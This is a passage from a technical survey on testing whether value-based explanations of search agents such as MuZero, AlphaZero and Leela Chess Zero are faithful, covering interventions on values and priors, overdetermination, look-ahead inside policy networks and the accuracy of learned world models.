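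The scores do not measure what fraction of an explanation's statements are true. Different explanations face different tests, and one that describes a few simple behaviours may get easier ones. FAX may also have an advantage because it checks its claims with the same kind of edit that the benchmark uses for scoring, so an explanation could earn points easily by repeating the results of those checks. Kim and colleagues discount such repetition in a second set of tests, on tables of medical, financial and criminal records, but describe no discount for Crafter. They acknowledge that they did not compare FAX with a method that got the same number of queries without aiming them at particular claims, and that no human took part in the evaluation.

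In the tests on tables, a language model with no access to the classifiers scored 0.74, more than FAX's 0.70, because it could guess what a sensible classifier would do. Similarly, someone who knows chess or Go well can predict many of a strong agent's moves whatever explanation they have read. A good test would therefore include positions where the agent plays badly or has unusual preferences, and measure how well people or language models predict its moves without the explanation.

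Editing the position has a more basic limit with MuZero, because the edit can affect the policy network's prior as well as the values. Suppose a value-based explanation implies that MuZero will attack instead of retreating once a certain enemy unit is gone. The researcher removes the unit, and MuZero attacks. A change in the prior alone may have caused the attack.

### Checking predictions against the rules of the game

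In 2022, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, in *Beyond Value*, adapted checklist testing, a method for testing language software, to agents that search with a learned model. They used the Tug of War agent described in the previous section, whose predicted states people can read. A tester writes rules that the agent's predictions should never break, and a database program finds every violation in the stored search trees. There are three classes of rules:

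- Static rules concern a single predicted state. There should be no unit on the field, for example, if no building could have produced it.
- Transition rules concern a change from one state to the next. The health of a base can't go up.
- Symmetry rules compare two predictions. If the tester swaps the top and bottom lanes, the predicted outcome should swap as well.

The developers checked the agent's predictions against rules in one game that it had lost. One rule was that a top base's health shouldn't rise by more than 5 points in a transition. Of the 103,520 predicted transitions, 26,540 broke this rule for the enemy's top base and 2,403 for the agent's own. Another 663 violations were predicted states with a unit that no building could have produced, and 611 of these came from the last decision before the agent lost. Then seven graduate students who had never seen the game wrote 126 rules,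 of which 98 followed from the game's rules and 12 described things that should usually hold.

This shows that the method finds errors, but it doesn't test faithfulness, and Lam and colleagues didn't measure how many of the errors changed a move. They note that the method doesn't work for MuZero, because people can't read its latent states and so can't write rules about them.

Symmetry tests are an exception, at least at the root of the search, because a researcher can rotate a real Go board and compare MuZero's values and visit counts before and after. If the explanation for a move is that it captures a weak group, the agent should play the corresponding move on the rotated board. A different move would suggest that something besides the group's weakness affected the choice, since rotating the board doesn't make the group stronger or weaker.

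### Changing values and priors inside the agent

To separate the effect of the values from that of the prior, a researcher has to change one of them and rerun the search. The replacement has to stay in place throughout the search, because new simulations would otherwise average it away. If the agent samples its move from the visit counts, the researcher should compare visit shares as well as moves.

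The formula from the section on MuZero gives the expected results for the three-action example:

| What the researcher changes | Shares of actions 1, 2 and 3 at 50 simulations | Shares at 800 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60, 0.35, 0.06 | 0.27, 0.71, 0.02 |
| All three values become equal | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 |
| All three priors become equal | 0.27, 0.54, 0.18 | 0.12, 0.81, 0.07 |

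With equal values, the shares match the priors, however long the search. At 50 simulations, action 1 therefore remains the favourite and its share rises from 0.60 to 0.70, which shows that the values had been lowering it. With equal priors, action 2 wins, so action 1 had led because of its prior. At 800 simulations, the agent prefers action 2. Equal values make it switch to action 1, while equal priors strengthen its preference for action 2.

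A more informative test varies one value in small steps and records when the move changes. At 50 simulations and with the original priors, the move changes once the value of action 2 reaches about 0.675, so the values do influence the move even though making them equal didn't change it.

Both interventions can have side effects. In Atari, overwriting one action's value with an extreme number stretches MuZero's value scale, so the agent may switch between two other actions whose values the researcher did not change. Researchers can avoid this fat-hand effect by holding both ends of the scale fixed.

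Equal priors cause a different problem in games with many moves. With 250 legal moves in Go, each would have a prior of 0.4%. MuZero gives untried moves the lowest possible value, so their scores would stay below about 0.15 throughout an 800-simulation search. The first move tried would then receive every simulation, unless its score fell below those of the untried moves, and the result would reflect the order in which the program lists the moves. Equalising the priors of only the two or three leading candidates would be better.

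Latent states are harder to change sensibly, because the researcher has to know what a change means. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example of how to do this, using an agent that learned to plan without a separate world model. The researchers first used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a concept from the agent's internal state, to find how the agent represented its plan. They then altered the internal state to make the agent form and carry out worse plans in levels designed for this purpose. The experiments are evidence that the plan representations influenced the agent's behaviour.

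Finding a concept with a probe would not have been enough, because a probe might reliably detect a weak enemy base in MuZero's latent state even if the value estimate doesn't use that information. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) distinguishes between the information that one can decode from a world model's state and the part that one can change to alter the model's predictions.

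In MuZero, altering the latent state changes both the policy and the value, because the same function computes them. To test whether the move changes because of the value, a researcher can run the search with the new value and the old policy.

### Two causes that are each enough

Suppose the values of actions 1 and 2 are swapped, so that action 1 has both the highest prior, 0.7, and the highest value, 0.60. The agent plays action 1. It still does so if the values are made equal, because action 1 has the highest prior, and if the priors are made equal, because action 1 has the highest value. A researcher who tried each intervention separately might conclude that neither the values nor the prior mattered.

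An effect is overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient to produce it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that interventions on neural networks systematically miss such causes, and that they are very common because many parts of a network have similar functions. A related problem is preemption, in which a backup takes over when the researcher disables the original cause. Overdetermination should also be common in game agents, since training pushes the prior towards the moves that earlier searches favoured.

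One test is to combine the interventions on priors and values. With equal priors, the agent chooses action 1 if it has its usual values and has no preference if the values are also equal, so the values are enough to produce the choice. Another test is to lower the value of action 1 further. Action 2 eventually wins, so the move does depend on the value, but the value first has to fall from 0.60 to about 0.32 at 50 simulations, or to about 0.45 at 800.

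Taken together, the two simple interventions sort moves into four groups:

| Does the move change with equal values? | Does it change with equal priors? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The agent needed the difference in values |
| No | Yes | The agent needed the difference in priors |
| Yes | Yes | It needed both |
| No | No | Either was enough, or something else decided |

"Because of its value" is a good short explanation only in the first group. In the third group, an explanation also has to mention the prior. In the fourth, a researcher needs to run the combined test before giving any explanation.

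### Internal states that never occur in play

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions often push a network into states it would never reach by itself. For example, if a network's normal states fill a disc of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a state 1.41r from the centre. This state is outside the disc, although both of its coordinates came from normal states. Three widely used intervention methods also produced such shifts in real networks.

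Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others can activate parts of the network that are otherwise inactive, and the network may then produce the output the researcher expected, but for the wrong reason.

Some evidence suggests that interventions rarely succeed through hidden pathways. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted such pathways in language models and tested ways to detect interventions that worked through them. On one task, measuring how far an altered state was from normal states did worse than guessing. Looking for individual units with unusual activity worked much better, provided that the hidden pathway produced such activity. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on this unusual activity. However, that figure could miss other kinds of hidden pathways, and it comes from language models,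 not game agents.

The problem affects some tests of MuZero more than others. Changing a latent state is risky because the altered state passes through networks that were not trained on anything like it. Overwriting a search value at the root is much safer because the value only enters a fixed formula, so a new value within the usual range cannot activate a hidden pathway. This is an advantage of value estimates over most other things that researchers try to explain inside neural networks.

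### Tests that check a summary

An explanation can pass a test that doesn't check whether the reason it gives is correct. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses systems that describe a network's internal state in a sentence and then use a second model to rebuild the state from that sentence. A good reconstruction shows that the sentence identifies the state, but not that it correctly describes what the state does, and some of its clauses may contribute nothing to the reconstruction. An invented example is "It attacks because the enemy's base is weak, which gives it a 62% chance of winning." The number alone is enough to recover the agent's estimate, so the explanation would pass this kind of test whatever reason it gave for the attack.

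Passing behavioural tests doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that when a language model explains its own answer, the explanation can correctly name the answer's cause even though the computation that produced the explanation never drew on that cause.

A system that turns search statistics into sentences, like the one Lu and colleagues built for FrozenLake, needs two tests. The first is to change the statistics given to the language model and see whether its explanation changes to match. If it gives the same reason for very different statistics, it is probably relying on general knowledge of the game. The second is to check whether those statistics influenced the move, which requires rerunning the search.

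Even intervention scores can be higher for the wrong explanation. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) studies circuits, small parts of a network that researchers propose as the mechanism behind some behaviour. The usual score measures how closely the network's output stays the same when researchers replace the computation outside the circuit. The paper reports pairs of equally large circuits in which the one with the better score reproduces the network's behaviour less well. Researchers who use an intervention score should therefore also check how well the explanation matches the network's ordinary behaviour.

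### A protocol for testing value-based explanations

The following steps are for MuZero but would work for other agents that search, with changes where their selection rules differ.

1. **State the claim precisely before running anything.** "The agent values attacking" is too vague. "In these positions, MuZero would not have chosen its move if the leading candidates had had equal search values" is a claim that can fail.

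2. **Choose the positions by a fixed rule.** Include moves that turned out badly, and include both positions where the highest prior and the highest value belong to the same action and positions where they don't. For every position, save the priors, search values, visit counts, number of simulations and random seed.

3. **Repeat each search without changing anything.** If the agent uses random noise, the move may vary by itself. An intervention has an effect only if it changes the visit shares by more than this.

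4. **Equalise the values of the leading candidates at the root, then their priors, then both.** Keep everything else the same, including the ends of the value scale. Sort the moves into the four groups above.

5. **Find the smallest change in value that alters the move.** Raise the value of the runner-up in steps of, say, 0.01, and separately lower the value of the chosen action. A move that changes after a drop of 0.02 depends on its value much more delicately than one that needs a drop of 0.28.

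6. **Run a control that should do nothing.** Overwriting the values after the last simulation can't affect MuZero's choice. If the move changes anyway, there is an error in the experiment.

7. **Test the reasons that refer to the game.** If the explanation mentions a weak base, strengthen the base in the real position and write down the expected move first. Cheng and colleagues describe a useful counterpart, which is to remove features that the explanation treats as unimportant and check that performance hardly changes. Have someone predict the same moves without seeing the explanation, for comparison.

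8. **Report the results together with the interventions that produced them.** *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) shows why, with a test that randomly swaps parts of a network's internal state. Swapping each part with a probability of 0.1 supports a claim about mild changes, and a probability of 0.5 supports a different claim about severe ones. In the same way, a result for value changes of up to 0.05 at 800 simulations says nothing about larger changes or shorter searches.

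## How much do planned moves depend on values rather than on the learned policy?

A simple way to test whether an agent needs its search values is to turn off the search and see how well it still plays. In MuZero, this is close to making all search values equal, so that the policy prior determines the move.

### Playing without search

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues ran this experiment on eight tasks in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. Five were games: Ms. Pacman and Hero from Atari, a small maze game called Minipacman, Go on a 9×9 board, and Sokoban, a puzzle of pushing boxes onto targets in which one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The other three were control tasks: swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot), making a simulated cheetah run, and making a simulated humanoid stand. MuZero ran between 10 and 150 simulations per move, depending on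 the task.

MuZero uses search to produce the visit counts that the policy network learns from, to pick moves in training games, and to pick the finished agent's moves. Hamrick and colleagues trained versions that used search for only some of these purposes. A one-step lookahead supplied the training targets when full search didn't, and the agent sampled its moves from the policy network when search didn't pick them. In the table, 0 is the score of an untrained agent and 100 is that of the full MuZero. None of the three versions searched during the final test.

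| Task | Search only for training targets | Search only for picking training moves | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

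The last column shows how well a normally trained MuZero plays without search. It keeps at least 87% of its score in all eight tasks except Acrobot and Go, and loses nothing in Hero. In Go, the agent won 72% of its games against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program, with search but only 40% without it.

We can't infer from these scores how many moves the search values changed. In Sokoban, the share of solved levels fell from 97% to 85% without search. Suppose a level takes 50 moves and the policy network makes the level unsolvable on 0.3% of them. It would then solve about 86% of the levels, since 0.997 to the power of 50 is 0.86. Search could therefore produce nearly the whole improvement by correcting one move in several hundred. Search could also change many moves without changing the score, because an agent without search might take a different but equally good route.

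A more direct measure would be how often the most visited action differs from the action the policy network rates most probable. A clear difference has to come from the values. Hamrick and colleagues report scores but not this count.

### Values that trained the policy

If the policy network alone would have picked the same move, the agent didn't need the values from the current search, even if they also favoured that move. But the network may favour the move because of earlier searches. The agent learned nothing in Acrobot when search didn't pick its training moves, and nothing in Sokoban when its training targets came from a one-step lookahead. Across the eight tasks, a version trained without full search for either purpose had a median score of 46.7, compared with 90.3 for the version that used it for both.

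This is the kind of retraining evidence needed for the argument about Dreamer's critic. It supports the claim that search during training shaped the policy, but it doesn't explain why the policy favours a particular move. It also can't isolate the effect of the values, because removing search from training changes which positions the agent sees.

### Deeper and longer searches

Hamrick and colleagues also limited how many steps ahead the search could look during training, then tested the resulting policy network by itself. The limit made little difference in most tasks. Even in Sokoban and Go, looking two steps ahead was enough for reasonable performance. Greater depth still helped in Go, where the rank correlation between depth and score was 0.96. It also helped, more weakly, in Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, but it made the policy worse in Minipacman.

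They then gave trained agents up to 625 simulations per move on every task except Go. More simulations give the values more weight relative to the prior, as the section on MuZero explained. Scores rose with the number of simulations in Acrobot and Sokoban but fell in Minipacman. The median score with 625 simulations was 4.7 points below the score with the usual number, possibly because errors in the learned model add up over long lines of play. Making these agents' moves depend more on values therefore often didn't improve their scores.

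Search can't make up for much of the policy network's missing experience when the value network lacks the same experience. To test whether search matters more in unfamiliar situations, Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and moved them to new ones. With the learned model, search improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, and scores dropped sharply beyond that. With the real game as the model, the gains were somewhat larger, especially for agents that had seen few mazes. But these agents still scored far below agents trained directly on the test task.

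### Values without the policy

Hamrick and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, keeping the values and removing the policy prior. They replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. After the search, the agent played the action with the highest value. "The agent chose this action because it had the highest value" would be a faithful explanation of every move this agent made.

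Scores collapsed with any amount of breadth-first search, even when the search used the real game instead of the learned model. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each action once and compare the values. The agent that did this played much worse than one that followed the policy network.

Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value network makes larger errors for actions that the policy rarely takes, because it has seen few of their consequences. Ordinary tree search mostly avoids such actions, since the prior steers it elsewhere. The prior therefore influences the move in two ways. It adds a preference of its own, and it keeps the search in the part of the game where the value estimates are most reliable. An explanation that lists only values leaves out both. (He and colleagues compared learned and uniform priors more directly, as the next section describes.)

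### When the policy and the value network disagree

In most games, researchers can't easily tell whether the policy or the value network is right when the two disagree. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* by training AlphaZero on Tic-Tac-Toe, a 4×4 version of it, and Connect Four. These games are solved, so the true value of a position is known.

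AlphaZero soon played Tic-Tac-Toe perfectly with search. But Grupen and colleagues checked its value network on every legal position and found many large errors, including confident predictions of a loss in winning positions. The errors were largest for positions that AlphaZero had rarely or never visited in training. In one example, the policy puts most of its probability on a winning move while the value network predicts a loss.

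This can happen because AlphaZero's training has one term for errors in the policy and another for errors in the value, but nothing that requires the two to agree. To measure the disagreement, Grupen and colleagues first turn the values into a policy. They take the value network's estimate v for the position after each legal move and apply a softmax, which converts a list of numbers into probabilities:

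$$\pi_v(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{v(s'_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s'_b)}}$$

Here s′ₐ is the position after move a. They then compare this with the search policy π_p, which consists of the visit shares, using the KL divergence from the section on MuZero:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_p \,\|\, \pi_v) = \sum_a \pi_p(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_p(a \mid s)}{\pi_v(a \mid s)}$$

They call the result policy-value misalignment. It grows as the search policy favours moves to which the values give little probability.

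Suppose one of five legal moves wins, the other four lose, and the search puts all its visits on the winning move. If the value network wrongly rates all five resulting positions as lost, each move gets a probability of 0.2 and the misalignment is log 5, or about 1.61. If the network is exactly right, with values of 1 and −1, the winning move gets a probability of only about 0.65 and the misalignment is still 0.43. The values lie between −1 and 1, so the softmax cannot make one move more than about 7.4 times as likely as another. The measure is therefore better for comparing two agents on the same positions than for deciding whether one agent is consistent.

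The measure also uses one-step values, which differ from the search values that steer AlphaZero's simulations. This difference helps to explain how search can hide the errors. When a simulation plays an immediately winning move, AlphaZero uses the rules to determine that the game is over and records a real win instead of the value network's estimate. A display of search values could therefore be correct even when a display of one-step values is wrong. MuZero lacks this protection because its search doesn't detect finished games.

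Search also hides weaknesses in the policy network. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023), the dissertation that includes this work, AlphaZero played considerably worse when it replayed its Tic-Tac-Toe games without search, sampling each move from the policy network. Some of the drop may come from the sampling, since one unlucky move can lose a game. Still, the result contrasts with the Atari scores above. Even in a tiny game, an agent may need search during play, because training only had to make the policy network good enough for search to correct it.

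### Training the two to agree

Grupen and colleagues' remedy, VISA-VIS, changes AlphaZero's training in two ways. The first, value-informed selection (VIS), has the agent choose at random whether to draw each move from the search policy or from the softmax over one-step values. Since either can determine the next move, training pushes them towards agreement.

The second part, value-informed symmetric augmentation (VISA), adds positions to the training data. For each position, the program generates equivalent ones by rotating the board, reflecting it or swapping the players' pieces. The value network should give these the same value as the original, reversed when the pieces are swapped. The program adds the version whose estimated value differs most from the original's.

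Over all Tic-Tac-Toe positions, VISA-VIS cut misalignment by about half. It also reduced the average value generalisation error, a squared difference with a maximum of 4, from 1.44 to 0.64. Errors above 3 became 6.9 times rarer, falling to 0.6% of positions. When Grupen and colleagues tested each part of the method separately, VIS accounted for the drop in misalignment, while both parts reduced value errors, most of all when combined.

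For comparison, they trained an AlphaZero that started its games from random positions, so its training covered the whole game. It made almost no large value errors, but its misalignment was higher than that of ordinary AlphaZero. They conclude that accurate values can still be inconsistent with the policy. Another possible reason for the misalignment is the softmax, which produces some even when both networks are right.

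The larger games have too many positions to check them all. Grupen and colleagues ran 100,000 games in which AlphaZero played the move with the lowest search probability, which led it into unfamiliar positions. They collected the endgame positions where its value error exceeded 1.

| Game | Positions found | Value error, AlphaZero → VISA-VIS | Misalignment, AlphaZero → VISA-VIS |
|---|---|---|---|
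| 4×4 Tic-Tac-Toe | 10,241 | 2.63 → 1.20 | 1.41 → 0.327 |
| Connect Four | 52,768 | 2.36 → 1.29 | 0.975 → 0.425 |

The largest reductions, 76% in misalignment and 55% in value error, come from the first row. Grupen and colleagues picked these positions because AlphaZero had misjudged them, so another network would probably do somewhat better on them even without special training. The positions also arose from intentionally bad play, so they don't show how often the policy and values conflict in ordinary games. The networks were small and trained with 25 or 50 simulations per move, far below the scale of a full Go or chess program.

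Better agreement between moves and value estimates would make the statement "the agent played the move with the highest value" true more often, but not necessarily a better explanation, because the policy alone might still be enough to produce the move.

### Look-ahead inside the policy network

A network can learn to look ahead internally, in a single pass and without search. So the policy network may plan too, although so far it has looked like the part of the agent that doesn't.

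*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source chess engine in the style of AlphaZero. Without search, the network still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It has 15 layers and keeps a separate internal representation for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can edit the representation of one square and leave the others alone.

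In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White then moves a rook to h4 with checkmate. If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, its representation of h4 should matter, although no piece moves there until two moves later (counting each player's turn as a move). To test this, they made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network's. This made simple pattern recognition less likely to explain the results. They then ran Leela on the original position again, replaced the representation of one square in one layer with its counterpart from the changed position, and measured how far the probability of the correct move fell.

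In layer 10, replacing the representation of the third move's target square had an average effect equivalent to lowering a probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the first move's target and the changed square, even the most influential square in each puzzle had a much smaller average effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers, lowered the probability by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%. A probe could predict the third move from the network's internal state with 92% accuracy.

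These results are strong evidence of look-ahead in the puzzles Jenner and colleagues studied, but those puzzles were unusual. They started with 900,000 and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. They don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and their experiments followed a single line of play without testing whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz's follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), reports evidence that the network considers several lines and processes positions up to seven moves ahead. How it does so varies greatly from position to position.

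Another case besides chess is the Sokoban agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, whose internal plans the researchers altered in the experiment described earlier. It has neither a separate world model nor a tree search. Taufeeque and colleagues published further work on planning inside a Sokoban agent in 2026. Planning information may also be present in agents that do have a world model. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) suggest that policy and value networks may contain predictive information that makes up for errors in the model, but they don't test this.

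A high prior may reflect calculation that the network did before the search began. Suppose a display shows a prior of 80% and the highest search value for a knight move that leads to checkmate. The network may have already worked out the line to checkmate, so we can't assume that the prior was a hunch and that the search did the calculation that confirmed it. Part of the reason for the move would then lie in the prior, where nobody can read it as a value or a line of play. We also can't conclude that the network chose the move by comparing hidden values, because representing a future move is different from evaluating it against others.

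### When the policy overrides a solution it has found

An intermediate layer of the Leela network sometimes ranks the correct move first, but the network's final output is a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found thousands of puzzles where this happens, which they call forgotten puzzles, by reading off the move the network would play if it stopped after each layer. Nearly half of the 8,648 puzzles in their main collection end in checkmate.

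Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found that the look-ahead worked much as usual. The network represented the later moves of the solution, and changing those representations affected the probability of the correct first move, so something else had to be overriding the result. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3%. Its last layers also increasingly favoured safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal state to counteract this preference, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This is good evidence that a learned preference for safety caused most of these errors.

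Leela also has a value output, which uses the same internal layers as the policy. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value output gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy preferred. In the Tic-Tac-Toe example, by contrast, the policy was right and the value was wrong. Sandmann and colleagues selected puzzles in which the policy fails, so the figure doesn't show that Leela's values are generally better than its policy.

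The paper compares the forgotten puzzles with 23,601 others that passed similar filters and that the policy solved. Across both collections, the policy's choice had a lower one-step value than another move in at least 26% of cases, which gives some idea of how often the policy and the values disagree. These are difficult tactical positions, and the collections exclude puzzles that no layer solved, so the rate in ordinary games could be very different.

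Sandmann and colleagues also report that in these puzzles, the policy's training target, the share of search visits each move receives, would put almost all its weight on the correct move. The complete engine would then play the sacrifice even though its policy network prefers a quiet move. The policy network's preference can't explain that choice, so the search values were needed to produce it.

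## Do values computed in a learned model match what would happen?

Search values can be wrong even when an agent needs them to find a move, as the complete Leela engine does with the sacrifices. Leela searches with the real rules of chess, but MuZero also has to predict the positions it evaluates. Its search values can therefore be wrong because the value network misjudged a position or because the world model predicted the wrong one.

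### What a value-equivalent model has to get right

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provided a theory for models like MuZero's, which don't try to predict boards or screens. They start from the Bellman update. It takes any function v that gives each state a number, and computes a new number for each state by looking one step ahead:

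$$T_{\pi}v(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \Big]$$

Here π is a policy, r the expected reward and p the probability of each next state. A researcher chooses a set of policies and a set of functions. A model is value equivalent to the real environment if both give the same result for every policy and function in those sets. The model can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect these results. Adding policies or functions can only rule models out, and if the sets include every policy and function, only a perfect model qualifies.

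A year later, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to choose functions. It requires only that each chosen policy has the same value in the model as in the real environment. Many different models can meet this condition, even if it covers every possible policy. In a small gridworld with four rooms, one such model gave the correct value for every policy but often moved the agent diagonally, which the real grid doesn't allow. A display of that agent's plan could therefore show an impossible path next to a correct value.

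Grimm and colleagues also prove that planning in a model leads to optimal play if the model is right about every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state). The guarantee fails if the model is wrong about even one of these policies, since that one might be the best.

MuZero's training covers far less than this. Under some simplifying assumptions, the 2021 paper shows that a low MuZero loss keeps the model's value error small for a single policy, the one MuZero currently follows. The two-move game shows why this isn't enough for planning. Suppose the agent always attacks after A. The model correctly predicts 10 points for the attack, but it predicts 12 for the retreat, which actually earns 2. The model's value for A under the agent's policy, 9.0, is therefore right. But a search that tries the retreat will value A followed by the retreat at 0.9 × 12 = 10.8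 and recommend it. In the real game, that plan is worth 1.8, less than the 4.8 for B.

As a partial remedy, Grimm and colleagues stored earlier versions of MuZero's policy and trained the model to predict the values of those versions too. This slightly improved the median score across 57 Atari games.

### Simulated states that leave the real path

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, looked at the latent states themselves. They trained MuZero on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Two numbers, position and velocity, describe the real state, and the latent state had four. They then took a successful run and traced it through the latent space in two ways. For one path, they encoded every real observation. For the other, they encoded only the first observation and let the dynamics function predict the rest from the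 same actions.

The two paths should overlap if simulated states mean the same as encoded ones. But across experiments, the simulated path repeatedly went through a completely different region. MuZero's loss has no term that keeps the paths together. De Vries and Voskuil write in a blog post about the project that the values along the two paths nevertheless stay similar, although their animation doesn't show this.

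If they are right, this is value equivalence in practice: the values agree even though the underlying states don't. In that case, a probe trained on encodings of real positions may be inaccurate on states deep in a search, because those lie in a part of the latent space that its training data didn't cover.

de Vries and colleagues propose two additions to the loss. One penalises the distance between a simulated latent state and the encoding of the real state, and the other trains a decoder to rebuild the observation. According to the blog post, the distance penalty can keep the simulated path much closer to the encoded one, which makes the simulation slightly easier to understand.

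### Where the value errors are largest

He and colleagues measured how far MuZero's predictions were from real returns. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout, and they saved copies at different stages of training. In the versions they used, chance plays no role, so a starting state and a sequence of h actions determine all the rewards. The error for a sequence is

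$$\left|\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^{k} r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^{k} \hat{r}_{t+k} \;\right|$$

where r is the real reward and r̂ the predicted one. To get the error for a policy, they average the difference over the sequences that the policy would produce and then take the absolute value. The value network isn't involved, so this tests the world model alone.

The first test used the agent's own policy, which should be the easiest case because that policy collected the training data. Errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew over longer ones. The longest horizons were 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, the same lengths the model was trained on. So the model wasn't fully value equivalent even for the one policy that its training covered.

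He et al. then tested every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and of 4 actions in the other two environments. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to take them. In all three environments, the error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to get stronger with training, possibly because the agent's policy became more predictable, so the agent tried fewer alternatives.

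They also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies, which played better. This limits what planning can achieve, because a search can't find a better policy if the model gives that policy the wrong value. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because 5 steps are too few for different policies to earn different rewards.

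In the last experiment, He and colleagues let the agents plan with and without the learned prior. They removed the value network from the search to isolate the world model. When a simulation reached a new state, it continued with random actions inside the model and added up the predicted rewards.

| Environment | Learned model, equal priors | Learned model, learned prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some extent, but much worse than the same search with the real environment as its model | Better than the policy network alone, given enough simulations |
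| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Better than the policy network alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Failed completely | Improved with more simulations, but never beat the policy network alone |

A search without the prior spends more of its simulations on unlikely actions, where the model is less accurate. He and colleagues tested this directly in Cart Pole and found larger value errors along the simulated lines when all actions had equal priors. Hamrick and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation for the failure of breadth-first search, but they blamed the value network. The model and the value network probably both have this problem, since they learn from the same games.

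The failure in Breakout may not come from errors in the learned model. In the two control tasks, removing the prior hurt the search more with the learned model than with the real environment, which points to errors in the model. Breakout didn't show this difference, so a search with equal priors and random play may be a bad way to plan there with any model. These agents also lack the value network of the complete MuZero, which scored well above its policy network alone throughout training.

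### Why "why not B?" is hard to answer

Comparing search values to explain why an agent played move A and not move B can be misleading, because the two values may not be equally accurate. A's value comes mostly from lines that the agent often plays, while B's comes from lines that it rarely plays, where the model's errors are largest. Suppose A has a search value of 0.60 with a typical error of 0.02, and B has a value of 0.52 with a typical error of 0.12. B could then easily be worth 0.60 or more, so the gap of 0.08 is poor evidence that A is better. Running more simulations of B won't settle the question if they all use the same faulty model.

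An explanation that cites a value estimate may be faithful even if the estimate is wrong, because a wrong estimate can still decide a move. It is therefore much safer to say "the agent estimated B at 0.52" than "B would have been worse".

Training probably also corrects overestimates of B better than underestimates, because an agent that overrates B will tend to play it, see the real result and learn from it. If the model underrates B, the agent will rarely play it, so the error can last. A low value for a rejected action may therefore mean only that the agent has hardly ever tried it. This is an inference from how MuZero learns, since He and colleagues report the size of the errors but not their direction.

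With a simulator, researchers can check the learned model's values by playing out moves A and B many times from the real position and comparing the average returns. This comparison doesn't depend on the model's estimate of B. It is usually impossible with a human opponent or a real robot, where the model's estimate may be the only one available.

### Impossible positions with sensible values

Guei and colleagues wanted to know why MuZero plays so well despite such errors. They trained one MuZero model for each of five games (9×9 Go, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong), each with a decoder that turned latent states back into boards or screens. The decoder didn't greatly change how well the agents played. The Breakout agent, for example, averaged 359 points with it and 383 without.

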